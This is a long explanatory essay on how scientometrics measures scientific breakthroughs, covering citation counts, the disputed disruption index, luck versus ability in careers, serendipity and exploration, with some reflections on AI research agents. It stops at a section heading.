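# Where scientific breakthroughs come from, and what AI research agents would need to make them

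## What counts as a breakthrough, and how is it measured?

A scientific breakthrough is a result that changes what scientists in a field think is true or possible and opens a line of work for others to follow. The discovery of DNA's double helix is a standard example. Historians have mostly studied breakthroughs one at a time, but scientometrics, the quantitative study of science through its records, covers many at once. Its researchers analyse papers, citations, patents, grants, prizes and careers, often by the million. Along with economists and psychologists, they have tried to work out how much discovery depends on luck, exploration, teamwork, early success, instruments and individual ability.

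Their findings also bear on how many breakthroughs AI research agents could bring. Companies and laboratories now build these agents, which use tools to plan, run and write up research steps by themselves. If discovery is limited mainly by a shortage of intelligence, cheap machine intelligence should bring many more breakthroughs. It will bring fewer than the fall in its price would suggest if discovery depends mainly on experiments, instruments, time or luck. Working out where breakthroughs come from, and what limits them most, requires a way to tell a breakthrough from an ordinary result.

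*Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) defines breakthroughs as jumps in conventional knowledge that lead to new scientific and technological trajectories. They can be recognised only afterwards, by their outcome. Risk, novelty and the crossing of disciplines raise the odds of a breakthrough, but none of these is necessary or sufficient. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) cites a 2020 finding by Wuestman and colleagues that most breakthroughs answer a question researchers were already asking and fit the current literature. A breakthrough therefore doesn't have to overturn anything, and measures of importance and upheaval can pick out different papers. Researchers commonly use citation counts, expert judgement and the disruption index to measure breakthroughs.

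### Citation counts

The simplest marker of a breakthrough is the number of later papers that cite it. Raw counts mislead because citation habits differ between fields and change over time. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) reports that the median number of citations a paper received within five years of publication rose from two in the 1980s to nine in the 2000s. Researchers therefore compare each paper with others from the same field and year, and call it a hit paper if it ranks near the top, usually in the top 1% or 5%.

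Within any such group, a few papers receive a large share of the citations. The distribution is roughly log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of the counts follow a bell curve while the counts themselves have a long right tail. If the median is nine citations and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 1.2, the average is about 18 and a paper needs about 147 citations to enter the top 1%. With a median of two and the same spread, it needs only 33, so a paper with 50 citations would be in the top 1% of the second group but not the first. The skew also makes averages misleading, since one famous paper can raise the mean of a whole department.

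A citation shows only that an author listed a source. People cite to credit an idea, borrow a method, criticise, or persuade a referee, and Larrègue and Gingras stress that no single number can capture that variety. Franzoni and Veugelers review evidence that highly novel papers take longer to reach the top of the citation rankings, so a count made two or three years after publication will miss some of them.

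### Prizes and expert lists

Experts can judge the content of work, which citation counts don't measure, so scientometricians use Nobel Prizes and lists of milestone papers and landmark patents. These selections are short and incomplete, and they appear late. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics or geology, and at most three people can share a science prize. Committees also make their choices, often decades after the work, knowing how widely others have used it, so a prize is not wholly independent of citations.

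For these reasons, researchers use prizes more often to test other measures than as the outcome to explain. If a numerical score tracks breakthroughs, prizewinning papers should do well on it.

### The disruption index

A heavily cited paper may extend a line of work or replace it, and the count alone does not distinguish the two. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed the disruption index, also called the CD index, in 2017 to separate them. Their reasoning was that if later authors cite a work and ignore the sources it built on, the work has displaced those sources. If later authors cite the work together with its sources, it has consolidated them. For any focal work the score is

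D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later papers that cite the focal work but none of its references, b is the number that cite both the focal work and at least one of its references, and c is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the focal work. Analysts usually count only the papers of the next five years. The score runs from −1, fully consolidating, to 1, fully disruptive.

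A paper with a = 6, b = 2 and c = 2 scores (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. If all eight papers that cite it had also cited its sources, a would be 0, b would be 8, and the score would drop to −0.8 with the same number of citations. The index depends on what later authors cite, whereas measures of novelty describe what a paper draws on. One such measure is based on atypical combinations, which are pairs of sources that papers cite together far less often than chance would predict.

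The formula doesn't require a work to have many citations. Larrègue and Gingras point out that a work cited by only three papers can score 0.33, if two of them cite it without citing its references and the third cites both.

### Has science become less disruptive?

In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk calculated the index for about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score of papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. Between 1980 and 2010, the average score of patents fell from 0.38 to 0.03 in drugs and medicine and from 0.30 to 0.06 in computers and communications. Scores fell fastest in the early years. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, breakthroughs still happen but make up a smaller share of a fast-growing literature. More than 300 news outlets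 reported on the study, and it came up in United States congressional hearings.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced the fall to records with no listed references. For such a record, b and c must both be zero, so the formula reduces to a/a and a single later citation gives it the maximum score of 1. A bug in the plotting software had left 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1 out of the published histograms, although they were still included in the averages. Holst and colleagues randomly sampled 100 papers and 100 patents that scored 1 and had no listed references, then checked the original documents. They found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work, which the databases had failed to record. Such gaps become rarer over the years as record-keeping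 improves, and this lowers the average score. When they removed the records that scored 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) responded in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* by running the critics' own statistical model, which includes a separate term for works without references, on the original data. The predicted score still fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. The fall for papers is slightly smaller than the gap between the averages they report for all papers (0.040) and for papers that won a Nobel Prize (0.131).

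Park and colleagues also objected to the critics' data. Holst and colleagues had relied mainly on SciSciNet, an open database, because licensing rules kept the Web of Science records used in the 2023 study private. Park and colleagues estimate that a fifth of the SciSciNet sample is not research. It contains at least 2.8 million editorials, obituaries and similar items, along with 456 *For Dummies* guides and some children's books, none of which would be expected to cite anything. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked by hand, 48 also appear in Web of Science, and 45 of those have their references properly recorded there. The 2023 study had left out the other three. Park and colleagues add that some works without references belong in the data because their authors had little to cite, such as the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum entanglement.

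The criticism of SciSciNet is fair, but it does not vindicate the original curve. By Park and colleagues' own figures, records with a score of exactly 1 make up 4.3% of the Web of Science papers, so they alone would contribute 0.043 to the average score. If the overall average of 0.040 describes the same set of papers, the rest average roughly zero. The decline also shrinks under a model that both sides have used, to 0.082, about a fifth of the raw declines reported in 2023. Missing references do not account for all of that difference, because part of it comes from the model's other controls, such as those for changing citation practice. The statistical significance of the remaining decline adds little, since with more than 20 million papers even a trivial trend would be significant.

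*Nature* published the critique and the reply together on 12 August 2026. By then the critics had softened the claim in their title, writing that the artefacts "can partially drive" the measured decline. Vincent Ginis, who led the critical study, told his university, VUB in Brussels, that the correction removes a reason for believing science is becoming less groundbreaking, but does not show that it is becoming more so.

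### Citation inflation

A second difficulty would remain even if the records were flawless, because science produces more papers each year and each paper lists more references. Petersen and colleagues estimate that the total number of citations therefore grows by about 5% a year, doubling every 13.6 years, and they call this growth "citation inflation". The average article in *Nature* listed 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020.

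To see why this matters, one can rewrite the index as

D = [(a − b)/(a + b)] / [1 + c/(a + b)]

The numerator always lies between −1 and 1. The ratio c/(a + b) in the denominator has no upper limit, and it grows as reference lists lengthen, because each added reference brings in the later papers that cite it. In the earlier example, the numerator is 0.5 and the denominator is 1.25, which again gives 0.4. Suppose the author adds one reference to a famous paper that 90 other later papers cite. If none of those 90 cites the focal work, and none of the six papers that cite the focal work but not its original references cites the famous paper, c rises from 2 to 92. The score then drops to 4/100, or 0.04, even though the paper's content and reception have not changed.

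To test the idea, Petersen and colleagues simulated citation networks over 150 periods, with realistic growth in papers and references. The index fell much as it does in the real data. When they froze the length of reference lists at period 108, the index stopped falling and began to rise. They also compared 18,644 articles published in *PNAS* between 2011 and 2015. About an eighth appeared in PNAS Plus, a longer online format, and averaged 57 references, compared with 41 for the rest. The longer articles had scores slightly closer to zero, and the difference in references accounted for all of the gap. Authors chose the format, so it was not randomly assigned, but the two groups were nearly alike in team size and citations.

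Their last test was a regression on 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, with controls for references, citations and team size. The remaining time trend was tiny, and slightly upward after 2008. This is good evidence that disruption did not change dramatically in those two decades. It is weaker evidence about the period from 1945 to 1995, when the decline that Park, Leahey and Funk reported was steepest.

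Funk's group has a partial answer, which is to drop c from the formula and use (a − b)/(a + b). This removes the term that longer reference lists inflate most directly. Park and colleagues find that this version declines too. Petersen and colleagues reply that it is also vulnerable, because habits such as self-citation and following hyperlinks from one paper to its sources raise b without changing how original the work is.

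Evidence that doesn't rely on citations would help. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 105 studies, some of which use the wording of texts, the similarity of products or the rate at which new firms displace old ones. Most report a decline, with exceptions in particular domains. Three of its five authors also wrote the 2023 study, and it counts how many studies point in each direction without pooling their effect sizes, so it can't be used to estimate how large the decline is. By contrast, *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) reports that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, particularly in information technology. Both results can be true, because the number of highly disruptive patents may grow while their share of all patents shrinks.

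Outside researchers have not settled the dispute. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, do not take a side and attribute much of the deadlock to closed data. Holst says his team reconstructed the Web of Science analysis and that the critique holds there. Funk told The Economist that Holst's team did the reconstruction improperly. Other researchers cannot easily check who is right without open access to the records.

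### What the index can still be used for

The objections matter most for comparisons across decades. They matter less when an analyst compares research articles from the same field and year, with reference lists of similar length, and excludes records without references. In such a group, a high score does mean that later authors tended to cite a work without citing its sources. The score is then evidence of how people used the work, whether or not disruption has declined since 1945. Results that mix periods need more care, including the link between team size and disruption, which turns weakly positive in Petersen and colleagues' analysis.

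Scores on the index agree with expert judgement on average, but poorly in individual cases. Nobel-winning papers score about three times as high as the average paper, and Park and colleagues report a mean of 0.270 for 37 landmark patents against 0.123 for patents in general. But while Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.62 over five years, a paper by Kohn and Sham that laid the basis for a standard method of calculating the properties of molecules and materials scores −0.22. Kohn later received a Nobel Prize for that line of work. People who used the method kept citing the theory it was built on, and the index counts this as consolidation. The 2001 paper on the human genome also has a slightly negative score. Petersen and colleagues note that it lists 452 references, while Watson and Crick's paper lists six.

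Arts, Melluso and Veugelers, whose work Franzoni and Veugelers describe, searched the titles and abstracts of papers in a very large database for words and phrases that had never appeared before, then counted how many later papers reused them. These text-based measures identified Nobel-winning papers more accurately than traditional citation-based ones.

Country rankings show how misleading the index can be outside its proper range. Larrègue and Gingras re-examined data from a 2026 study in *Science* by Cui and colleagues and found Iraq and Nigeria at the top, with positive scores for 57.5% and 56% of their papers, compared with 26.9% for China. They suggest that small or poorly funded research systems have different referencing habits, or that authors there replace international sources with local ones. Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors raise a similar doubt about whole disciplines. In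 a 2026 *Research Policy* article, summarised in the blog post *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026), they argue that high scores in the social sciences mostly reflect relabelled ideas, missing citations and subfields that ignore each other.

Funk himself calls citations a useful proxy that remains some distance from the ideas and knowledge researchers want to measure, in remarks reprinted in *Meta Morsels 3* (Curry, 2026). He does not defend the index as a direct measure of originality.

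### From correlation to cause

Most research on scientific careers finds correlations but can seldom establish what causes them, and a better marker of breakthroughs would not change that. Scientists with large grants may write more hit papers because the money helps, or because agencies choose people who would have written them anyway. A promising early result could also lead to both the grant and the later papers.

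In a well-known 2011 study, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared researchers funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, with researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research. The Hughes group produced more novel work, with more hits and more flops. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, the three economists warned that they could not tell whether this came from the institute's longer and more tolerant grants or from how it chooses researchers.

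Teams, reference lists and collaboration distances have all grown since 1945, while disruption scores have fallen. Petersen and colleagues observe that any quantity that rises over the years will therefore seem linked to lower disruption, even if the two are unrelated.

Among 64,385 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, Cui and colleagues found that the chance of writing a highly disruptive paper falls with career age. Larrègue and Gingras object that the data may show only that young and old researchers cite differently. To get closer to a cause, Cui and colleagues compared the age of the references in American and British papers before and after the United States ended mandatory retirement in 1994. Larrègue and Gingras reply that the estimates are statistically significant only for 1998 and 1999, and amount to about 0.3 years. Because the law applied to every scientist in the country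 at once, the comparison also can't separate its effect from that of anything else that changed in America but not in Britain during those years.

Such a study uses a natural experiment, a real event that assigns people to different conditions almost at random. Research funding provides many of these, because agencies score proposals and fund those above a cutoff. For example, an agency might score applications out of 100 and fund those with 70 or more. Applicants who scored 90 differ in many ways from those who scored 50, so comparing their later careers would mix the effect of the money with the effects of those differences. Applicants who scored 70 and 69 are much more alike, and one reviewer's leniency might have determined which side of the cutoff either fell on.

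A method called regression discontinuity exploits this. The analyst plots a later outcome, such as the share of applicants who go on to write a hit paper, against the score, fits one curve to the points below the cut-off and another to those above it, and measures the jump between the curves at the cut-off. Suppose the share rises smoothly from 4% at a score of 50 to 7% just below the cut-off of 70, is 8% just above it, and rises to 12% at 90. The estimated effect of the grant is then one percentage point, whereas simply comparing the top and bottom applicants would give an estimate of eight.

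The estimate is trustworthy only if nobody can push an application precisely over the cut-off and nothing else changes there. Analysts check this by comparing the earlier records of applicants just above and just below the cut-off, and by looking for a suspiciously large number of scores just above it. If some applicants below the cut-off get money elsewhere, the jump understates the effect of receiving a grant and needs a correction. Few applicants score close to the cut-off, so estimates are often imprecise. They also apply only to these marginal applicants, who may respond to a grant quite differently from top researchers. The method works only for things that someone hands out at a threshold, such as grants. Luck and intelligence aren't handed out this way, so researchers have to study them with statistical models of whole careers.

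## How much of a breakthrough is luck?

One way to estimate the role of luck is to measure how well the success of a scientist's other papers predicts the success of a given paper. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) divides a paper's citations into a part that is constant for each scientist and a part that varies from paper to paper, and interprets the varying part as luck. Later studies of careers in film, music and software have borrowed this model, so its assumptions matter beyond physics.

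### The random impact rule

Of the 236,884 physicists who published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010, Sinatra and colleagues studied the 2,887 whose careers lasted at least 20 years, with at least ten papers and at least one every five years. They counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. Only 5% of these physicists had a paper with 200 citations or more, and 20% had no paper with more than 20.

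Most of the physicists published their most cited paper within 20 years of their first, and changes in how many papers they published each year were enough to explain this pattern. To test whether ability also faded with age, the team randomly shuffled the citation counts among each scientist's own papers, leaving the number and dates of the papers unchanged. If ability had faded, the most cited papers would have come earlier in the real careers than in the shuffled ones. The team found no detectable difference.

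Under the random impact rule, a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any other they publish. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn published his prizewinning work after Yale had forced him to retire. Citations per paper did not climb before the biggest hit or stay higher afterwards. The rule also held in samples from six other disciplines, including biology, chemistry and economics.

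The rule is about timing within a career, so scientists can still differ greatly from one another. Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model without such differences, in which every paper is drawn from the same distribution and physicists vary only in how many papers they write. It reproduced when the best papers appeared but not how highly cited they were. It also did not explain why physicists with a very highly cited paper usually had a strong record even without it.

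### Separating the scientist from the paper

The team therefore gave each scientist a constant, the Q factor. A paper's ten-year citations are then

citations = Q × p

where p is a fresh random draw for each paper, from one distribution that is the same for everybody. Both quantities are roughly log-normal. In the physics data, the natural logarithm of p has a mean of 0.92 and a variance of 0.93, while the logarithm of Q has a mean of 0.93 and a variance of 0.21. A median scientist with a median draw therefore gets about six citations. A Q one standard deviation higher multiplies that by 1.6, and a p one standard deviation higher multiplies it by 2.6.

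Multiplying Q by p means adding their logarithms, so the variances of those logarithms add too. For a single paper, luck accounts for 0.93 of the total variance of 1.14, or 82%, and Q for the other 18%. Over a career, good and bad luck partly cancel. In an average over 28 papers, roughly the median output in the fitted model, luck contributes a variance of 0.93/28, or 0.03, so Q accounts for about 86% of the variance between scientists.

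Q is fairly stable. Sinatra and colleagues estimated it separately for the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers each. For 95% of them, the two values differed by no more than chance would explain. Q also ranked Nobel laureates above other physicists more accurately than total citations, the single best paper or the number of papers, which was the least accurate measure.

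The model can also be used to estimate how much publishing more papers raises the citations of a scientist's best one. A physicist with a Q of 1.2 needs about 100 papers for the best one to reach 30 citations, while a physicist with a Q of 10 can expect 250 from the same number. Doubling their output adds seven citations to the first physicist's best paper and more than 50 to the second's. Sinatra and colleagues conclude that productivity does little for scientists with a low Q, although both physicists' best papers gain between a fifth and a quarter more citations.

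### The equal-odds rule

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton reached a similar view decades earlier. Under his equal-odds rule, the ratio of hits to total output stays roughly constant, so people tend to produce their best work in the years when they produce most. His explanation is that creative ideas are new combinations whose value nobody can know beforehand.

In *Scientific Creativity* (2021), Simonton scores an idea by multiplying its originality, usefulness and surprise, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Surprise is high when the scientist had little reason to expect the idea to work. An idea with scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 gets 0.32, and a zero on any of them gives zero overall. High scores are therefore rare, and a scientist who wants more of them must accept more failures. Some of this is true by definition, since an idea that was sure to work cannot score highly. Simonton also concludes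 that if nobody knows an idea's value in advance, generating ideas must be followed by a separate step that tests them.

Simonton expects quantity and quality to go together between scientists as well as within careers. There are exceptions, such as Mendel, who published only eight papers according to Hambrick's (1998) summary of Simonton's theory. If the odds were strictly equal for everyone, scientists would differ only in how much they published. Sinatra and colleagues had to abandon that assumption, and their results support equal odds within one person's career but not between people. They also found that physicists with a higher Q publish more, a link they call slight, though the fitted values imply a correlation of about 0.34.

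### Does luck matter more in some fields?

In *Success and luck in creative careers*, Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2020) applied the model to 28 kinds of career in science, film, music and books. They calculated the share of the variance that comes from p, which would be 0 if luck had no effect and 1 if only luck mattered. The share ranged from about 0.50 in classical music to 0.555 in space science and astronomy. Among the sciences, theoretical computer science (0.517) and engineering (0.523) were at the low end, and political science (0.546) was near the top.

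These differences are statistically significant, but too small to guide any decision. The overall share of luck is also uncertain. In the supplement to their 2019 preprint, Janosov and colleagues list fitted values for physics that imply a share of about 0.54, compared with 0.82 from the fit by Sinatra and colleagues. The two studies used different databases, ways of selecting careers and fitting methods. The supplement's values for psychology, which is missing from the 28 fields, imply a share of 0.73, although that fit may have failed. Luck appears to account for at least half of the variation between papers, but the evidence doesn't support a more precise figure or a ranking of fields.

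### What many attempts can achieve

If luck varies this much from paper to paper, making more attempts is a way to get a better best result. Suppose p is log-normal, its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 1 (close to the 0.96 in the physics data), and the median attempt has a value of 1. The best of N independent attempts then has a median value of e^z, where a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z with probability 0.5^(1/N). For ten attempts, that probability is 0.933, z is 1.50, and the best result has a median value of about 4.5.

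| Attempts | Median value of the best | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – |
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 times |
| 100 | 11.7 | 2.6 times |
| 1,000 | 24.5 | 2.1 times |
| 10,000 | 45 | 1.8 times |

Doubling Q would double every value in the middle column. Beyond the first ten attempts, making ten times as many raises the value only a little more than doubling Q would, and by 10,000 attempts the increase is smaller than from doubling Q.

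Even so, a machine that can easily make many attempts has an advantage. If an AI research agent makes 1,000 attempts while a human group makes ten, and the two have the same Q, the agent's best result will typically be worth about 5.5 times as much as the group's. With only a fifth of the group's Q, the agent's best result would typically still be slightly better. Among the physicists, a fivefold gap in Q is about 3.5 standard deviations, so making more attempts could compensate for a very large deficit in Q.

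The calculation assumes that someone can pick out the best result. Suppose instead that a judge chooses among 100 attempts using scores that have a correlation of 0.5 with the logarithm of the true value. The chosen result is typically worth about 3.4, compared with 11.7 if the best is always chosen, and raising the number of attempts to 1,000 increases it only to about 5. If the judge chooses at random, extra attempts add nothing. A good verifier therefore helps more than a tenfold increase in attempts. Proof checkers verify correctness almost perfectly, but they don't assess whether a theorem was worth proving.

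The attempts must also be independent. A system that submits 1,000 variations on one idea has made far fewer than 1,000 independent attempts. The spread of outcomes matters even more. The best of 100 attempts is worth only 3.4 with a spread of 0.5 but about 138 with a spread of 2, so making more attempts helps most where outcomes vary most. The physics spread comes from published papers, which usually took months of work and had already passed peer review. Nobody knows whether cheap machine attempts would vary as much, and attempts won't be cheap where each one needs a laboratory experiment.

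### Why Q need not be ability

Researchers estimate Q from citations alone, by averaging the logarithms of a scientist's citation counts and subtracting a constant that is the same for everyone in the field. Anything that increases citations to all of a scientist's papers will therefore raise Q, including a well-known university, a field with many potential citers, good collaborators or a reputation that makes people read the scientist's work. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics would be the same whichever of these explained Q. They found that dropping any one collaborator barely changed a scientist's Q, but this doesn't rule out the influence of a whole laboratory or network, most of which remains when one person is removed.

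The attention a film or book gets can be only weakly related to its quality. Janosov and colleagues measured a work's impact by how many people rated it. That number had a correlation of only 0.15 with critics' scores for films, and 0.02 with readers' average rating for books. A director could therefore have a high Q by reliably drawing audiences to films that critics thought ordinary. Scientists may cite more carefully than audiences choose films, but a citation count still measures attention. The results on Nobel laureates are some reassurance that Q reflects quality, though prize committees can also see citations and reputations.

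Calling p luck raises a similar problem, because p includes everything about a paper that the scientist's average doesn't predict. A physicist might spend three years on an ambitious experiment and then write a routine conference paper in a week. The difference in citations would count as luck in the model, even though the physicist chose both projects and knew which had more potential. So the 82% is better read as an upper limit on luck in single papers, at least in these data.

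### Hot streaks

The model also assumes that Q stays the same throughout a career. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 20,040 scientists and several thousand artists and film directors. Each of a scientist's three most cited papers, taken alone, fell at a random point in the career, as the random impact rule requires. But their timing was not independent, since the two most cited papers came back to back 1.57 times as often as in shuffled careers.

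The best fit was a model in which a person's typical performance rises for a while and then falls back. On this model, 90% of scientists had at least one hot streak, usually only one, and a streak typically lasted about four years. Scientists did not publish more papers during a streak. A streak can begin at any point in a career, so the biggest hit can come at any time. This explains why the random impact rule holds even though papers are not independent draws.

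The clustering is modest in absolute terms. In a career of 50 papers, two papers placed at random will be neighbours 4% of the time, and a factor of 1.57 raises that to only about 6%. It is also unclear what a streak consists of. It might be a good idea that yields several papers, a productive collaboration or a burst of attention. Liu and colleagues found that the second-biggest hit was about equally likely to come before the biggest as after it. This counts against the simplest reputation explanation, in which a famous paper draws readers to whatever its author publishes next, although new readers may also go back to the author's earlier papers. Later work links the start of a streak to a period of exploration before it.

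### The same pattern in software

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) studied programmers to test whether these patterns depend on how scientists cite each other. In *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, they used public records from the code-sharing site GitHub to follow people who publish software packages. They measured each project's impact by how many other packages came to depend on it. Their main analysis covered about 14,000 careers, roughly five times as many as the physics study.

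The timing of the biggest hit was again nearly random. Its average position was 0.548, where 1 is the end of a career, compared with 0.562 expected by chance. The slight lean towards early projects was stronger in longer careers. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that early projects attracted attention more easily, for instance because they entered a less crowded field.

They also tested whether a programmer's advantage lasts. If it comes from a permanent trait, a person's first and twentieth projects should be about as similar in impact as the first and second. If one success lifts only the next few projects, the similarity should fade as projects get further apart. They found both patterns, since the correlation between one person's projects fell with distance but levelled off at about 0.25. In the physics model, the corresponding figure is 0.21/1.14, or 0.18, at any distance.

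It is unclear how much of the persistence is permanent. In the main analysis, about a fifth was permanent and the rest was fading momentum. But the researchers had no records of package dependencies between January 2020 and August 2022, so they filled the gap with smoothed estimates, which can look like momentum. When they left those estimates out, the permanent share rose to 35% in one half of the sample and 100% in the other. They describe the lasting factor as positional advantage, a mixture of skill, visibility and standing on the platform, rather than as ability.

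Ibrahim and Zaki then compared the same programmers before 2020 and after January 2023, when AI coding tools had become common. The weight of the lasting factor rose by 0.035 more than it had in an earlier group as that group aged, with a confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.23. The weight itself is only about 0.3, so the study could have missed a large change in either direction. It also has no data on which programmers used the tools. The study found no sign that AI has changed the balance between luck and lasting advantage, but it is weak evidence that the balance has stayed the same.

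### Accidents in research

So far, luck has meant an outcome that nobody could predict. Scientists also use the word for serendipity, when a researcher finds something valuable by accident. In *Serendipity*, Ohid Yaqub (2018) distinguishes four types based on whether the researcher was trying to solve a particular problem and which problem the finding solved.

| Type | What the researcher was doing | What the finding solved | Example |
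|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Working on a particular problem | A different problem | William Perkin tried to make the malaria drug quinine and got a purple dye |
| Mertonian | Working on a particular problem | That problem, by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear wanted rubber that could stand heat, and found that rubber mixed with sulphur toughened on a hot stove |
| Bushian | Exploring without a particular problem | A problem people already had | Wilhelm Röntgen was studying cathode rays when he found X-rays, which doctors soon used to examine broken bones |
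| Stephanian | Exploring without a particular problem | A problem that came up later | Édouard Bénédictus saw a dropped flask crack without shattering, and later used the coating that had held it together to make safety glass |

The distinction affects how far automated search can go. An agent that makes 1,000 attempts at a fixed target, with a verifier that checks only for that target, can benefit from an accident like Goodyear's, but it would have rejected Perkin's dye as a failed batch of quinine. To benefit from an accident like Perkin's, a system has to notice that an unwanted result is interesting and be free to change its goal. It also needs real-world observations that can differ from what it expects, which is one reason new instruments matter.

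It is hard to say how often breakthroughs begin this way. Discoverers like to tell such stories, often years later, and nobody records the accidents that researchers discarded without investigating. The examples prove that serendipity happens, but they provide no rate to compare with the figures for Q and p.

### Would someone else have found it?

A scientist can also be lucky by reaching a result before anyone else. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. If the necessary knowledge is in place and many people are working on a problem, it may hardly matter which of them succeeds. Simonton notes in *Abstracts 400-599* that the extreme form of this view makes the psychology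 of individual scientists irrelevant to explaining creativity.

The sociologist Robert Merton (1961), in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, went further and argued that simultaneous discovery is the normal pattern in science. He and Elinor Barber had collected 264 cases of it, of which 179 involved two discoverers, 51 three and 17 four. He argued that many discoveries have only one name attached because rivals gave up when they saw the result in print. He still believed in genius, and thought a great scientist makes many discoveries that would otherwise have taken many other people to make.

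However, duplicates do not prove that a discovery was inevitable. In *Little Science, Big Science*, the historian Derek de Solla Price (1963) imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples at random. On average, two people would grab the same apple in 184 cases, three in 61 and four in 15, which is close to Merton's counts. The model produces too few of the largest groups, with six or more people sharing an apple less than once on average, while Merton had 11 such cases. It also leaves 368 apples untouched. Science could therefore produce a long list of simultaneous discoveries and still miss more than a third of what it could have found at the time.

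The lists also use broad labels, which make discoveries look more alike, and so more inevitable, than they were. Thomas Kuhn argued in 1959 that the dozen or so people credited with discovering the conservation of energy had not all found the same thing. And the lists can't include discoveries that nobody has made.

When several groups are close to a result, luck probably decides who gets there first and changes the date by a few years at most. The delay can be much longer when few people are looking. Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and they had little influence until other botanists reached similar results in 1900. Luck may even decide whether a discovery is made at all if it depends on a rare accident, but simultaneous discoveries can't show how often that happens.

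Price's orchard also gives a rough idea of what more searchers would achieve. With 2,000 people instead of 1,000, the number of apples that somebody picks rises from 632 to 865, while the number that two or more people grab rises from 264 to 594. AI agents that join a crowded search will make some discoveries sooner but duplicate many others, unless they look where few people are looking.

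## Does exploration lead to breakthroughs?

Avoiding crowded research areas means accepting more dead ends. Researchers who study creativity describe a trade-off between exploration (trying new directions) and exploitation (working further in a known one). Exploitation builds expertise and a reputation in one area, but it can stifle originality. Exploration has more variable results, so it fails more often but is also more likely to produce something exceptional.

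A small example shows how the two can work together. Suppose a scientist will write 20 papers, and one topic in ten is rich. A paper on a rich topic is worth 10, and any other paper is worth 1. A scientist who picks a topic at random and never leaves it can expect a total of 38. One who changes topic for every paper can also expect 38, because the average paper is worth 1.9 either way. But a scientist who changes topic until they find a rich one, and then stays with it, can expect about 129.

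### What happens before a hot streak

Real careers show a weaker version of this pattern. In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) looked at what 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists worked on around the start of a hot streak. They dated the streaks from auction prices for the artists, IMDb ratings for the directors' films and ten-year citation counts for the scientists.

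They also had to tell when someone changed direction. For art, they further trained an image-recognition neural network to recognise styles. They used it to turn each artwork into a list of 200 numbers, and counted works with similar numbers as one style. For films, they built similar lists based on plot descriptions and which actors had appeared together. For each scientist, they linked any two papers that shared a reference, and counted each densely linked group as a topic.

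To measure how widely someone ranged in a given period, they used a form of entropy:

H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log n

where n is the number of works in the period and pᵢ is the share of them on topic i. The score is 0 if every work is on the same topic and 1 if every work is on a different one. Ten papers spread evenly over five topics score 0.70, and ten spread evenly over two topics score 0.30. John Fenn, the chemist who did his prizewinning work late in life, scored 0.55 before his hot streak. During it he concentrated on electrospray ionisation, a way of giving large molecules an electric charge so that an instrument can weigh them, and his score fell to 0.25. The painter Jackson Pollock went from 0.59 to 0.25 when he settled on his drip paintings.

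Liu and colleagues compared the real careers with 1,000 versions in which each streak started at a random date. In all three groups, people ranged more widely than expected before a streak and less widely than expected during it. Afterwards they returned to their usual habits.

A streak was less likely than usual to begin when people explored without then focusing, or focused without exploring first. It was more likely only when they explored and then focused, by 20.5% for artists, 13.8% for directors and 19.2% for scientists. These increases are relative, so if the usual chance were 10%, an increase of 19.2% would raise it to about 12%. Liu and colleagues call the effect modest.

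The result held when the team compared each person with their own habits, so it doesn't come from differences between adventurous and cautious people. But the focus could be a result of the success. A scientist who finds something valuable will write more papers about it, and those papers will share references, so the method will count them as one topic. This would not explain why people explored more beforehand, although some may have kept changing topics because nothing was working.

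The topic that scientists settled on was less likely to be the latest, the most cited or the most popular of those they had tried, so they apparently weren't just following early signs of attention. Liu and colleagues could still partly predict the scientists' choices from the features of each topic and the size of the teams involved. Their model had an AUC of 0.83, meaning that, given one topic a scientist went on to exploit and one they dropped, it would rank the exploited topic higher 83% of the time.

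### Mostly familiar sources, with a few unusual ones

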